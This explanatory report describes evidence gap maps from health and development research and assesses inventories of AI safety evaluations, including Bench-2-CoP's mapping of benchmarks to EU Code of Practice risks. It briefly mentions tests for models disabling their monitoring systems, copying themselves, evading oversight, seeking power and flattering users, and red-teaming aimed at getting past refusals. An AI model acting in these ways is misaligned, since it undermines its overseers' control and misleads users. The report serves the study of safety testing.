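# Evidence gap maps of AI safety evaluations

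## What is an evidence gap map, and how is one made?

An evidence gap map is a grid that shows how much research exists on each part of a subject. Its rows and columns are two sets of categories. In one map of research on homelessness, the rows are kinds of help, such as addiction support or end-of-life care, and the columns are things the help might change, such as health or housing stability. Each cell holds the studies on one combination of row and column. The makers search the literature under rules they wrote beforehand and place the studies they find in the grid. An empty cell means they found no research on that combination. Funders in health and international development use such maps to decide which studies to pay for next.

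People who test AI systems for danger have a similar problem taking stock of existing tests. Companies, universities and government institutes run many tests of, for example, whether an AI system might help someone build a weapon, but no single test shows which dangers have dozens of tests and which have none. An evidence gap map might show this. The method comes from fields where researchers count rather different things, though, so how much of it carries over depends on the details of the procedure.

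### Maps, systematic reviews and scoping reviews

*Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest instructions for making a map. It was written for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes reviews of research on social policy. According to the guidance, a map usually shows what evidence exists but not what that evidence found. The most common type is misleadingly called an "effectiveness map", though it doesn't show effectiveness. A cell with thirty studies of addiction support would look the same even if the support did nothing in any of them.

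Most evidence gap maps don't display the results of the studies they include. People who commission maps often misunderstand this, according to *Evidence and gap maps* (Saran and White, 2018), which compared the methods of about fifteen organisations. A few maps do display results, such as the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, a chart of evaluated police tactics that colours each study by its finding. Saran and White warn that this encourages vote-counting, where a reader tallies successes against failures as if every study were equally large and sound.

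Unlike an evidence gap map, a systematic review reports results, and it addresses a much narrower question, such as whether giving homeless people a flat straight away keeps them housed. The reviewers collect every eligible study, extract the size of the effect from each, assess how reliable each study is, and combine the findings. Map makers cover a whole sector and record only a few characteristics of each study.

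Scoping reviews, which describe the research in a field, are harder to tell apart from maps, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. *Key concepts and reporting recommendations for mapping reviews* (Li, Ghogomu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 guidance and methods documents and found 24 terms and 55 definitions for mapping work. *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* (Campbell, Tricco and Munn, 2023) draws probably the most useful distinction between the two. Scoping reviewers can start with an open question, such as how writers use a certain term, and develop their categories as they read. Map makers start with a closed question, such as whether the term appears in research on children, adolescents or older people, and generally set their categories before they read.

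Choosing the categories before reviewing the literature makes gaps visible. If the categories come from the literature, every row contains at least one study, and topics that nobody has studied don't appear. In *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?*, Fredlund, Rogers and colleagues (2024) mapped existing evidence and gap maps. They took the rows from the fields in which they had found maps, to avoid a large and mostly empty grid, and acknowledged that their map therefore could not show every gap.

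### Origins at 3ie and Campbell

Evidence mapping is older than the gap map. Saran and White trace it to 2003, when a research centre at Yale published a nine-step mapping process and the EPPI-Centre, a British review group, separated a map of the existing research on student planning from the synthesis of its findings. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds studies of whether development programmes work, developed the gap map in its familiar form. It produced its first in 2010, on the health and nutrition effects of agricultural programmes.

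Evidence gap maps were developed partly to help direct limited funds for new studies. By early 2017, 3ie knew of more than 4,000 impact evaluations and 400 systematic reviews in international development, according to *3ie evidence gap maps* (Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017). These were scattered across databases and websites, some behind paywalls. A map on agricultural risk showed little research on how to increase farmers' demand for insurance, and 3ie then funded 14 studies on the subject.

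The Campbell Collaboration adopted the format in 2017 or 2018 (people at Campbell give both dates). *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021) notes that Campbell's approach resembles 3ie's but covers more types of map, including maps of how programmes are run as well as whether they work. The 2020 guidance set the standard for publishing a map in Campbell's journal.

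### The Campbell procedure

The team first sets a question and a scope. For a map of programme effects, the team specifies the population, the interventions, the comparison (the alternative to the programme), the outcomes, and the study designs that qualify, together known as PICOS. The team also looks for existing maps to avoid duplicating one.

The team next designs the framework, which consists of the rows, the columns and any filters that a reader can apply, such as country or study design. White and colleagues call this the most important stage. Their first advice is to adopt a widely accepted international typology, if one exists, and revise it where it fits badly. For example, a map of disability research took both its rows and its columns from a World Health Organization matrix. If there is no such typology, the team turns to the strategy papers of the main agencies, then to project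 documents or earlier reviews. The categories should cover the whole scope without overlapping, so that each intervention clearly belongs in one category.

The map should also have few headings, with four to six on each side and four to six subheadings under each. White and colleagues describe this as "a few big holes rather than many small holes". People who work in a field push for more headings because they want to see their own programme named. The guidance includes a workshop exercise to address this. The organisers prepare about forty cards, each naming one intervention or outcome, with some overlap between cards. Participants add their own cards, sort all the cards into piles and name the piles. These names become the headings.

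Coders then try the draft categories on 20 to 30 studies. When a study doesn't fit any category, they prefer to broaden an existing one, because adding a new one each time soon makes the map unwieldy. The team also writes a dictionary that defines every label, ideally with a study from the map as an example.

Before the main work starts, the team submits a protocol containing the scope, the framework, the search strategy, the coding form, any checklist for judging quality and a plan for the analysis. *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* (Khalil, Welch and colleagues, 2025) recommends a protocol to reduce reviewer bias and to stop teams duplicating each other's work. Without one, a team that dislikes its map can change the map's boundaries without anyone outside the team knowing.

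The team searches several databases and records its search terms. It also searches registries of ongoing studies, so that funders can see whether someone is already working to fill a gap. Then it "unzips" existing reviews, checking that every eligible study in them is also in the map. Finally, it checks the references of the twenty or so most recent studies and looks for later work that cites any of the ten to twenty best-known ones.

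Two people screen the search results against the inclusion rules. Because a map is broader than a systematic review, it may involve screening 15,000 to 30,000 records rather than 2,000 to 5,000.

Coding means recording each included study's row and column, and which filters apply to it. White lists double coding of every included study among the principles that maps share with systematic reviews. Coders do not normally record whether the programme worked. They also have to decide what counts as one study, because a large trial can produce many papers. A single trial of housing for homeless people in five Canadian cities accounts for around 20 entries in the homelessness map, and a reader who took each entry for a separate experiment would badly overestimate the evidence. White and colleagues recommend distinguishing papers from studies but do not require it.

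The next step is critical appraisal, which means judging how far to trust each study. The guidance recommends appraising all included studies but does not require it. A team may appraise only the systematic reviews in its map, in which case it should at least code the design of the other studies so that readers can filter for, say, randomised trials. A team may also skip appraisal entirely, though White and colleagues advise against this.

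The leniency has a practical cause. Snilstveit and colleagues estimate that a detailed appraisal takes someone with advanced statistical skills two to four hours per study, so 3ie appraises reviews but not impact evaluations. The anaemia map listed on 3ie's *Evidence gap maps* page includes 2,196 impact evaluations. Appraising them at that rate would take about 4,400 to 8,800 hours, or roughly two to five years of full-time work for one person.

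Methodologists disagree about when a map can skip quality appraisal. Saran and White want every study appraised unless resources rule it out. Khalil and colleagues think appraisal is necessary when a team asks about effects, but not when it only charts the breadth of research. Some recent maps still skip formal appraisal. *Systematic mapping of threats to U.S. beef production* (2026), for example, used no formal tool, only brief notes on whether study designs seemed appropriate. Without appraisal, ten weak studies look the same on the map as ten strong ones, and a funder may conclude that the cell needs no more work.

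The last step is to display the results. A Campbell map is an interactive web page in which each cell contains bubbles that are larger where there are more studies. The bubbles are coloured by type of study and, if the team appraised the studies, by how much confidence they deserve. Clicking on a cell opens a list of its studies, with links. An accompanying written report gives the total number of studies, which readers cannot get by adding up the cells because one study may appear in several. White and colleagues expect the whole process to take a team of three or four people six to twelve months.

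### How closely map makers follow it

On the available counts, teams making evidence gap maps do not follow the methods guidance very closely. Fredlund and colleagues examined 145 maps from searches that ended in July 2021. Only 42% of the teams reported a protocol, and about 9% mentioned a plan to update. Some 125 of the reports mention gaps in the discussion section and 49 in the methods section, but only eight give any further detail on how the team identified them. Most of the rest simply assert that mapping, or the figure itself, revealed the gaps. Among mapping reviews more broadly, Khalil and colleagues report that more than 70% had no protocol.

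Campbell, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Methods used in the development, production and updating of evidence*, plan to check how closely maps made with EPPI-Mapper, a popular program, follow the guidance, which may provide better figures. A shared reporting standard would also help, but none existed when *Mapping Evidence on Care Interventions for People Living With Motor Neurone Disease* (2026) was published, though it mentions two in development. The name "evidence gap map" therefore guarantees little about how a map was made. Anyone bringing the method to AI would do better to follow the written guidance than to copy a typical published map.

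### Two kinds of gap

Snilstveit and colleagues distinguish an "absolute gap", where few or no impact evaluations exist, from a "synthesis gap", where there are many but no recent, good systematic review. Filling an absolute gap requires a new study, while a synthesis gap can be filled by reviewing the existing studies together, which is usually cheaper and may show that they already answer the question. 3ie treats a cell as a synthesis gap if its review is more than four years old or if newer studies have appeared.

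The kind of gap a map shows depends on what its makers included. If a map contains only reviews, an empty cell means that nobody has reviewed the subject, though there could still be many studies of it. White and colleagues insist that such a map shows "gaps in evidence synthesis" and not "gaps in evidence". A cell can also contain a review but no studies, because reviewers searched for research on the question and found none. This is still an absolute gap, and it is better documented than most.

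Some gaps appear only when a reader filters the map. Snilstveit and colleagues give the example of learner-centred teaching, a common way of building young people's skills. A map of the subject showed no evaluations from low- and middle-income countries, where 3ie's funders wanted to use the results.

### What an AI safety evaluation is

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study that measures whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, some harm. Three kinds are common, and the danger that a chatbot might help an amateur make a biological weapon can illustrate all three.

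A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For this danger, it could be five hundred multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The tester gives the model all the questions and reports the percentage it answers correctly. Anyone can later give the same questions to a different model and compare the scores.

In red-teaming, people attack the system as an adversary would. A few virologists might spend a week trying to get past the chatbot's refusals, changing tactics whenever one fails, and then write up what worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats this back-and-forth between expert and model as the key element. The Forum distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks by its emphasis on whether safeguards hold up under attack and its use in discovering risks that nobody had thought to test for.

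A trial with human participants measures people as well as the model. Researchers might give one group of biology students the chatbot and another group only a search engine, set both the same harmless laboratory planning task, and compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, lists such controlled trials as a common way to run "uplift studies", which measure the extra ability a model gives its user. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that the field relies too heavily on static benchmarks, red-teaming and ratings by outside annotators, and should directly measure harmful uplift beyond what conventional tools already make possible.

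The three results can differ for the same model. A model might answer nine questions in ten correctly and still give a student nothing beyond what a search engine provides. Or it might score modestly but help a great deal, because it responds patiently and catches the student's mistakes. A count of "evaluations of biological risk" that combines the three would hide these differences, which is a good reason for a map to show the testing method.

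### Changing the rows and columns

AI safety researchers could use most of the Campbell procedure with little change. A team can write a protocol, record its search terms and screen everything twice on any topic. But it would need a different framework and different checklists for judging quality, since most of the existing checklists suit studies of programmes or treatments.

A medical map has interventions, such as drugs and therapies, in its rows and outcomes, such as survival and pain, in its columns. Most safety evaluations measure a hazard rather than the effect of an intervention, so one natural replacement is to put risks in the rows and ways of testing in the columns. In PICOS terms, the population becomes the AI models under test, and the comparison becomes an older model or a search engine. Study design, which is usually just a filter in a Campbell map, becomes one of the two main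 dimensions.

Whether a map of AI safety evaluations counts as an evidence gap map could be disputed. Saran and White report that 3ie staff wanted to reserve the term for maps of programme effects, but Campbell's guidance allows a map of any research question. 3ie itself has used the same method with unusual axes, setting sources of big data against development outcomes, though it called the product a systematic map. Software engineers have their own version, the systematic mapping study. The closest precedent is probably a map of the tools, methods and metrics used to study links between agriculture and nutrition, because its entries, like benchmarks, are ways of measuring things. White adds that the programme behind that map required applicants for research funding to use it to justify their proposals.

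A small grid shows how an AI safety version would look. Every number in it is invented.

| Risk | Benchmarks | Red-teaming exercises | Trials with human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 14 (and 1 review) | 5 | 3 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 22 (no review) | 9 | 0 |
| Manipulation of users | 11 (no review) | 0 | 1 |

The top left cell shows that the makers found 14 benchmarks that test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and one review that compares them. The same row also has five red-teaming exercises and three trials. The cyberattack row starts with the fullest cell, 22 benchmarks, but nobody has reviewed them together. This is a synthesis gap, and a funder would probably learn more from a careful comparison of the 22 than from another benchmark. The last cell in that row is an absolute gap, with a count of zero, because no one in this imaginary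 literature has measured whether people break into computers more successfully with a model's help. The manipulation row has no red-teaming exercises and only one trial, which is thin support for any general conclusion.

The cells add up to 65, but if seven of the evaluations appear in two cells each, perhaps because a team ran a benchmark and a red-teaming exercise together, the map contains only 58 evaluations. The makers should print that figure at the top. The grid doesn't show how well the models did or whether the 22 benchmarks are any good. A zero means that the search found no trials, though a company may have run one and never published it.

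### A forum proposal from 2025

In February 2025, a contributor to an online forum of the effective altruism movement asked whether gap maps could help set research priorities and allocate money in AI safety. The post included a mock-up with 13 rows and three columns. The rows were policies that might speed up or slow down AI progress, such as taxation, research funding, sanctions, treaties and military intervention. The columns were the inputs to that progress: data, algorithms and compute (processing power). Each cell held a letter for low, moderate or high strength of evidence, loosely based on GRADE, the system that medical reviewers use to rate a body of studies. The contributor had not reviewed the literature and said clearly that all the letters were made up.

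The post proposed a map of policies that does not include safety evaluations. Unlike a Campbell map, it does not show where studies are missing, because all 39 cells contain a letter and "low" could stand for five poor studies or for none. Study counts would have shown the difference.

One reply came from someone who knew gap maps from health and development work. They thought a map would be useful where a field is settled enough to agree on the outcomes its interventions should produce, and they were unsure what those would be in AI safety. They did see a use for maps in answering the question "has anyone done this yet?" That is most of what a map of safety evaluations is for. Its makers don't have to settle which policies lead to which results, but they do have to agree on what to call the risks and which tests belong under each.

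## What have inventories of AI safety evaluations found, and how were they made?

Several groups have tried to list the existing AI safety evaluations. None of the inventories below follows the Campbell procedure, though some look a lot like gap maps. A funder or safety team would probably use these inventories today.

In the oldest inventory, Google DeepMind's *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) sorted the evaluations they knew of by type of harm. Three more inventories appeared in 2026. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies, but many of those are about evaluation in general, such as papers on whether test questions leak into a model's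 training data. The totals therefore can't be meaningfully added together, and the 210 and 195 benchmarks probably overlap a good deal.

### Which risks have tests?

Weidinger and colleagues began with six areas of harm, drawn from earlier lists of AI risks. The first is representation and toxicity, which covers systems that stereotype or insult people. The others are misinformation, leaks of private or hazardous information, malicious use, loss of human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental damage. They also recorded whether each evaluation looked at text, images, audio, video or a mixture. Their chart plots harm areas against these media, much like an evidence gap map.

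The group found few evaluations of information leaks, human autonomy or socioeconomic and environmental harm, and called this the coverage gap. Areas with many evaluations also had gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, about 14 dealt with binary gender and occupation, for example whether a model associates nurses with women. Several tests of discrimination covered only gender or skin colour and left out age, disability, religion, nationality and social class.

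The authors and their reviewers listed the evaluations "known to this group" up to 10 October 2023 and did not search a database, so an empty cell means that these people had not heard of an evaluation. All thirteen authors worked at DeepMind, and they probably knew machine-learning benchmarks better than, say, economists' studies of the labour market. A list drawn from memory can't support their claim that the absence of evaluations is "a clear signal" that nobody can currently evaluate the risk in question, and they themselves write that they don't assume the list is comprehensive.

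The empty video column in Weidinger and colleagues' chart is an example of an apparent gap. According to a footnote, evaluations of harms in video did exist, but the group left them out because they failed one of its two conditions for inclusion, that an evaluation had already been applied to a generative AI system. The rule is reasonable, but a funder who saw only the chart might pay for a new video test when running an old one on a new system would be cheaper.

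Yu and colleagues classified benchmarks by the risks they test, using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk management tool that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Category | What it covers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures, tested with fixed prompts, such as toxic language | 170 |
| Known unknowns | New forms of a risk that people expect, such as new ways around a model's refusals | 33 |
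| Unknown knowns | Problems that other research has documented but safety testers overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Eighty-one percent of the benchmarks test for dangers that researchers had already identified. Yu and colleagues conclude that models tuned to pass these tests may remain vulnerable to dangers the tests don't cover.

That may well be true, but the figure partly results from how the review selected papers. It included only papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract. It's hard to write a fixed set of tasks for a danger that nobody has thought of, so people tend to look for unforeseen behaviour through open-ended red-teaming. The review would have missed red-teaming reports without that word in the title or abstract.

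The last category also shrinks over time, because once a search for unknown unknowns finds a problem, later tests for that problem belong in another category. One of its two entries is a project in which language models wrote the test questions. Among other things, it found sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Researchers have since built tests specifically for sycophancy, and those would count as known knowns. The count of two is therefore a poor measure of how much effort the field puts into searching for unknown unknowns.

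The five unknown knowns are more useful to someone planning research, because the knowledge already exists and researchers only have to apply it to safety evaluations. For instance, machine-learning researchers have long known that models do worse on data unlike their training data. Few safety benchmarks test for this, although a model that behaves well in the laboratory and badly in unfamiliar conditions is an obvious danger.

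### Users, languages and media

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind reported two other gaps. To describe the first, they divided evaluations into three layers. For misinformation, a capability evaluation would measure how often the system makes false statements, a human interaction evaluation would test whether people believe them, and a systemic impact evaluation would test whether public trust in the news falls as a result. Most of the evaluations they knew of covered only capability. They called this the context gap, because whether a false statement does harm depends on who reads it and where.

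The second gap was in media. Three quarters of the evaluations covered text, and only four covered audio. According to the paper, this didn't reflect any judgement about where harm was likely. For example, speech recognition already worked worse for some dialects, but nobody had tested whether generative systems produced worse speech in those dialects.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reported the same three gaps from a review of more than 200 evaluations. All thirteen people who wrote the 2023 paper were among the sixteen who wrote this one, so it should not be treated as independent confirmation. Both papers are also dated, and a count that ended in October 2023 excludes evaluations built since then.

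Later inventories partly support the context gap. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) used isolated, single-turn exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and scores one reply, whereas real users argue, rephrase and come back the next day. But again the search term made this result more likely. Weidinger and colleagues accepted studies with human participants and still found few, which is better evidence of a shortage, at least among evaluations that a group at an AI company would know about.

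Solanke found that 165 of 195 benchmarks (85%) were only in English. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 openly available text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models in *SafetyPrompts*. Of these, 113 (78%) were only in English and ten were only in Chinese.

The two figures are close even though the teams built their lists separately, so English probably does dominate, but the extent of its dominance is less certain. Röttger and colleagues asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, where people would be unlikely to mention a safety test published in a Chinese journal. Yu and colleagues excluded papers not written in English, as did Ulurmak and Kurban. Searching the Chinese databases would be a sensible first step for anyone who wants to fund tests in other languages.

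### What the scores record

Yu and colleagues also looked at how benchmarks score models. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, the share of test items on which the model did the wrong thing. Under such a score, an insulting joke and working instructions for a weapon each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm. Of these, 14 give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on their developers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

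Solanke found a different problem. Benchmarks often use the same name for metrics that measure different things. The catalogue has one sheet for benchmarks and another for metrics, which records how each benchmark calculates its score and how the calculation differs from the standard one. For example, three benchmarks report a "safety score". In NESSiE, it measures whether a model withholds information that it has been told to protect. In CASTLE, it is an equally weighted average of several aspects of safety for individual students. In MedSafetyBench, it is a weighted score for medical safety. A model could easily score 90% on one of these and 50% on another without either figure being wrong.

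The same refusal rate can be good or bad, depending on the benchmark. If a benchmark consists of harmful requests, a safe model should refuse nearly all of them. OR-Bench measures over-refusal with requests that only look harmful, so a high rate there is a failure. Benchmarks also define "attack success rate" differently. Some count every attack that gets past the model's safeguards, some count only distinct strategies, and some take into account how harmful the answer was.

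The choice of metric can also change how safe a single model appears. NESSiE pairs each case in which the model should withhold something with one in which it should provide it. A model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on the first kind of case, but it would fail every pair under NESSiE's joint score, which requires the right behaviour in both cases.

Solanke found these examples by going through the metrics sheet and acknowledges that nobody has yet counted such cases systematically. The examples show that the problem exists and affects well-known metrics, but not how common it is.

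The main consequence for a map is that synthesis gaps may take more work to fill than they seem to. If 22 benchmarks in a cell all report an attack success rate but calculate it in six ways, it may be impossible to combine their results without rerunning the tests. A team making a map would do well to record how each benchmark calculates its score and ignore the metric's name.

### How the makers found their entries

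The inventories differ most in how their makers searched, and the search determines what an empty cell can mean.

Yu and colleagues ran a keyword search over the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences and the preprint server arXiv. They checked the abstracts by hand, then coded benchmarks in batches until they reached "saturation", the point where new entries stop revealing new patterns. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added nothing substantial, but they continued to 210 to be sure.

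Saturation comes from interview research, where it means that more interviews would produce the same themes. It works reasonably well for a claim such as "most benchmarks use pass/fail scores", but poorly for finding gaps, because a few rare entries can determine whether a gap exists. If 1,000 safety benchmarks existed and three of them tested for some unusual danger (both numbers are invented), a random sample of 210 would miss all three about half the time, leaving an empty cell in a map based on that sample. Yu and colleagues don't claim to have found every benchmark, and they ask readers to treat their exact counts as "indicative trends". That caution applies especially to the categories with five and two entries.

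Röttger and colleagues chose not to use keyword searches. They argue that combinations such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" return thousands of results and still miss datasets on bias or toxic conversation whose creators never use the word "safety". In January 2024 they put a list of 44 datasets online and invited additions, which brought in 51 more. They then followed the references in the papers behind those 95 datasets, and in the papers behind each new find, which added 49. This last step, called snowballing, resembles the reference check in the Campbell procedure. Snowballing finds clusters of connected work, so if a group of researchers neither cites the known datasets nor is cited by their creators, its work stays off the list unless someone in the group sees the website.

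Solanke doesn't describe a search or any rule for deciding what counts as a safety benchmark. The catalogue includes SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and a benchmark of financial intelligence, while Röttger and colleagues left out tests of factual accuracy unless they bore directly on safety. Either choice is defensible, but without a stated rule readers can't tell whether a missing benchmark was excluded or missed. Solanke does publish the instructions for extracting details from each paper. They are written as a prompt, which suggests that a language model filled in at least some of the fields.

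Ulurmak and Kurban come closest to what a medical reviewer would expect. They followed PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a checklist of 27 items to report in a systematic review. These include the search terms, the rules for including studies and the number of people who screened each record. PRISMA also has a flow diagram that accounts for every record between the search and the final count. They also used PRISMA-S, an extension that covers the search in more detail.

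An outsider can follow how Ulurmak and Kurban selected their records. Their searches produced 2,734 records, including 527 duplicates. They screened the remaining 2,207 by title and abstract and rejected 1,818. They read the other 389 and excluded 16, which left 373. They counted developers' system cards and similar reports separately, retaining 11 of 24.

The counts reported under PRISMA also help readers spot possible problems with the search. Searches of Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic literature, were added on 2 July 2026 and returned 2,497 records between them. If the total of 2,734 includes all of these, the other sources, including arXiv, supplied only 237 records together. That would be surprisingly few for a field that publishes so much on arXiv. The supplementary material may explain this.

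PRISMA is a reporting standard, though, so a team can meet it without being especially careful. If one person screened all the records, the team complies by saying so. Ulurmak and Kurban leave independent duplicate screening to future updates. Their contribution statement lists only Ulurmak under "investigation", so one person probably made most of the 1,818 rejections alone.

### The inventories compared

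The table below shows how each inventory compares on seven safeguards that a good evidence gap map would have. It also includes one more inventory, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools). "Not reported" means that the paper does not mention the safeguard, though the team may have used it.

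| Inventory | Public protocol | Database search | Two independent screeners | Measured coder agreement | Quality appraisal | Open data | Update plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Not reported | No | Not reported | Not reported | No | Yes | No, only a suggestion |
| Röttger and colleagues | Codebook only | No | Two reviewers, independence not stated | Not reported | No | Yes | Yes |
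| Yu and colleagues | Coding rules only | Yes | Not reported | No figure | Partly | Yes | Not reported |
| Solanke | Extraction rules only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Yes | No schedule |
| Ulurmak and Kurban | On request | Yes | No | Not reported | Yes | Partly | No schedule |
| Li and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | With language models only | Partly | Yes | Not reported |

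Open data is the one thing nearly every team does well. Röttger and colleagues even published the datasets they rejected, with reasons, so readers can tell whether a missing dataset was rejected or overlooked. Ulurmak and Kurban are rated "partly" because their paper describes the full record of extracted data as supplementary material, but their data statement lists it as available on request.

As far as the papers show, no team published a protocol before searching, but most makers of evidence maps don't report one either.

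The column on coder agreement contains no usable figure.

 

Two of Yu and colleagues' coders labelled the same ten items and discussed their differences, but they published no agreement statistic. After that, one author coded each benchmark and another checked it. Li and colleagues had three language models check the first author's coding of which risks each benchmark covers, and the models suggested no change in 99.1% of cases. Li and colleagues note that this isn't independent coding, since a checker who sees an existing answer tends to agree with it. So when an inventory shows nine benchmarks for one risk and six for another, it is unknown whether a second team would have sorted them the same way.

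Under quality appraisal, "partly" means the makers recorded features of each benchmark's method without judging how far to trust the result. Only Ulurmak and Kurban gave each study a confidence label (high, moderate or low) and notes on risk of bias. They describe the labels as aids to comparison, not formal grades of certainty.

### Did benchmark production peak in 2023?

Two of these inventories seem to disagree about when the field grew fastest. Solanke counts 57 benchmarks from 2023, about four times as many as in 2022, followed by an 18% fall in 2024 and a steeper one in 2025. Solanke takes the decline as a sign that the field is moving from making benchmarks to curating them. Li and colleagues report that the field grew from two benchmarks in 2023 to 40 by early 2026, with the sharpest growth in 2025.

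The obvious explanation is a difference in scope. Li and colleagues count only benchmarks for agents, and few people were building agents in 2023. If researchers have moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, the total number of benchmarks could fall while the number for agents grows.

Going by citation dates, about 8 of Li and colleagues' agent benchmarks come from 2024 and about 22 from 2025. Solanke's percentages imply about 47 benchmarks of all kinds in 2024 and fewer than 39 in 2025. If Solanke's catalogue contained all of the agent benchmarks, the number of other benchmarks must have dropped from about 39 in 2024 to 17 or fewer in 2025. That could have happened, but Solanke describes no drop that large. It seems more likely that the catalogue lacks many of the agent benchmarks. Some may be missing because the definitions of a benchmark differ. For example, Li and colleagues include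 PoisonedRAG, which is mainly a paper about an attack method, and another cataloguer might not call it a benchmark.

Scope explains the 2024 discrepancy much less well. Röttger and colleagues, whose scope is similar to Solanke's, found 43 datasets from 2023 and 59 from 2024, a rise of 37%, whereas Solanke reports a fall. About a fifth of their datasets were not made purely for evaluation, which affects the totals but is unlikely to have turned a fall into a rise. The true rise was probably larger, because following references tends to miss recent datasets. A dataset from November 2024 had almost no chance of being cited by the time they stopped searching in mid-December.

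The fall in 2024 that Solanke reports therefore looks like a product of how the catalogue was made. New benchmarks take time to gather citations and a reputation, so a cataloguer who relies on either will always find an apparent recent decline in production. Solanke treats the 2026 figure as provisional because the year was not over, but doesn't extend that caution to 2025. Li and colleagues also searched for later papers that cite three well-known agent benchmarks, which favours recent work.

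The question is still open for 2025, but it would be easy to settle because both teams have published their data. Anyone could look up Li and colleagues' 2025 benchmarks in Solanke's spreadsheet. If most of them are there, researchers did abandon other kinds of benchmark in large numbers, but if most are missing, the decline reflects gaps in the spreadsheet.

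## Which evaluations should be counted?

An empty cell may mean that nobody has done the research, or only that the map makers' rules excluded it. The clearest AI safety example is a study that checked nearly 200,000 benchmark questions against a European list of dangerous abilities and found no questions for three of them. This was mostly due to which benchmarks the study included.

### How three rows came out empty

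The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks, and a Code of Practice sets out how they should do it. The Code lists capabilities (what a model can do, such as help with cyberattacks) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as discriminate). *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) took 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code and used a language model to label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of these each question tests.

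By these labels, 53.7% of the questions test for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and 28.9% for discriminatory bias. None tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. None tests whether a model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, either.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
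| BBQ | Questions that invite social stereotypes | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written academic questions | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 |

Most of these are tests of general knowledge, reasoning or bias. An exam question about European history can't show whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer, so the zeros are not surprising.

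Prandi and colleagues compiled a table of 23 commonly used benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They kept those whose questions might test something in the Code and dropped coding and mathematics tests because these measure technical performance. They didn't apply this rule consistently. They added Humanity's Last Exam, which was in none of the companies' documents, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. They left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, without giving a reason, although their table lists it as used by both OpenAI and Anthropic. They then report a near-total lack of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with only 17 in the whole corpus.

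Dropping the coding tests probably helped empty the row for AI research. The table also included SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs and was arguably the closest thing there to a test of AI research ability.

Dedicated tests for many of these dangers existed outside the Bench-2-CoP corpus. Yu and colleagues' list of 210 safety benchmarks includes WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, and Cybench and CVE-Bench, which test hacking. It also includes SAD, which tests a model's knowledge of itself, and MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking in text-based games. The Bench-2-CoP corpus has 17 questions on weapons, 31 on hacking, 11 on self-reasoning and 15 on power-seeking.

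Published tests existed even for the three empty rows by August 2025, when the study first appeared. The evaluation group METR had released RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Apollo Research had tested whether models would disable the systems monitoring them, and the UK's AI Security Institute had published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself.

The second version of the paper has the same six benchmarks and the same zeros. In it, Prandi and colleagues say they aren't claiming that no other safety tests exist, and they mention that METR and Apollo run specialised, often confidential, evaluations for companies. Their aim was to compare what the Code requires with what developers publicly offer as evidence. That comparison is reasonable, though leaving out SecureBio weakens it. Their broader conclusion, that the field has no standardised way to detect these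 abilities, doesn't follow from six benchmarks chosen mostly from developers' reports. Röttger and colleagues found that publications announcing new models use only a small fraction of the available safety datasets, so a corpus built from such publications will tend to show more gaps than the field has.

Loose inclusion rules can hide a gap. Yu and colleagues count any benchmark meant to reduce harm from AI, and they searched for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "alignment", "bias" or "privacy". Their list includes C2SaferRust, which is about translating code into a language less prone to memory errors. One of the five entries in their category of overlooked risks is a 2017 paper that discusses children's rights and data ethics but doesn't test an AI system.

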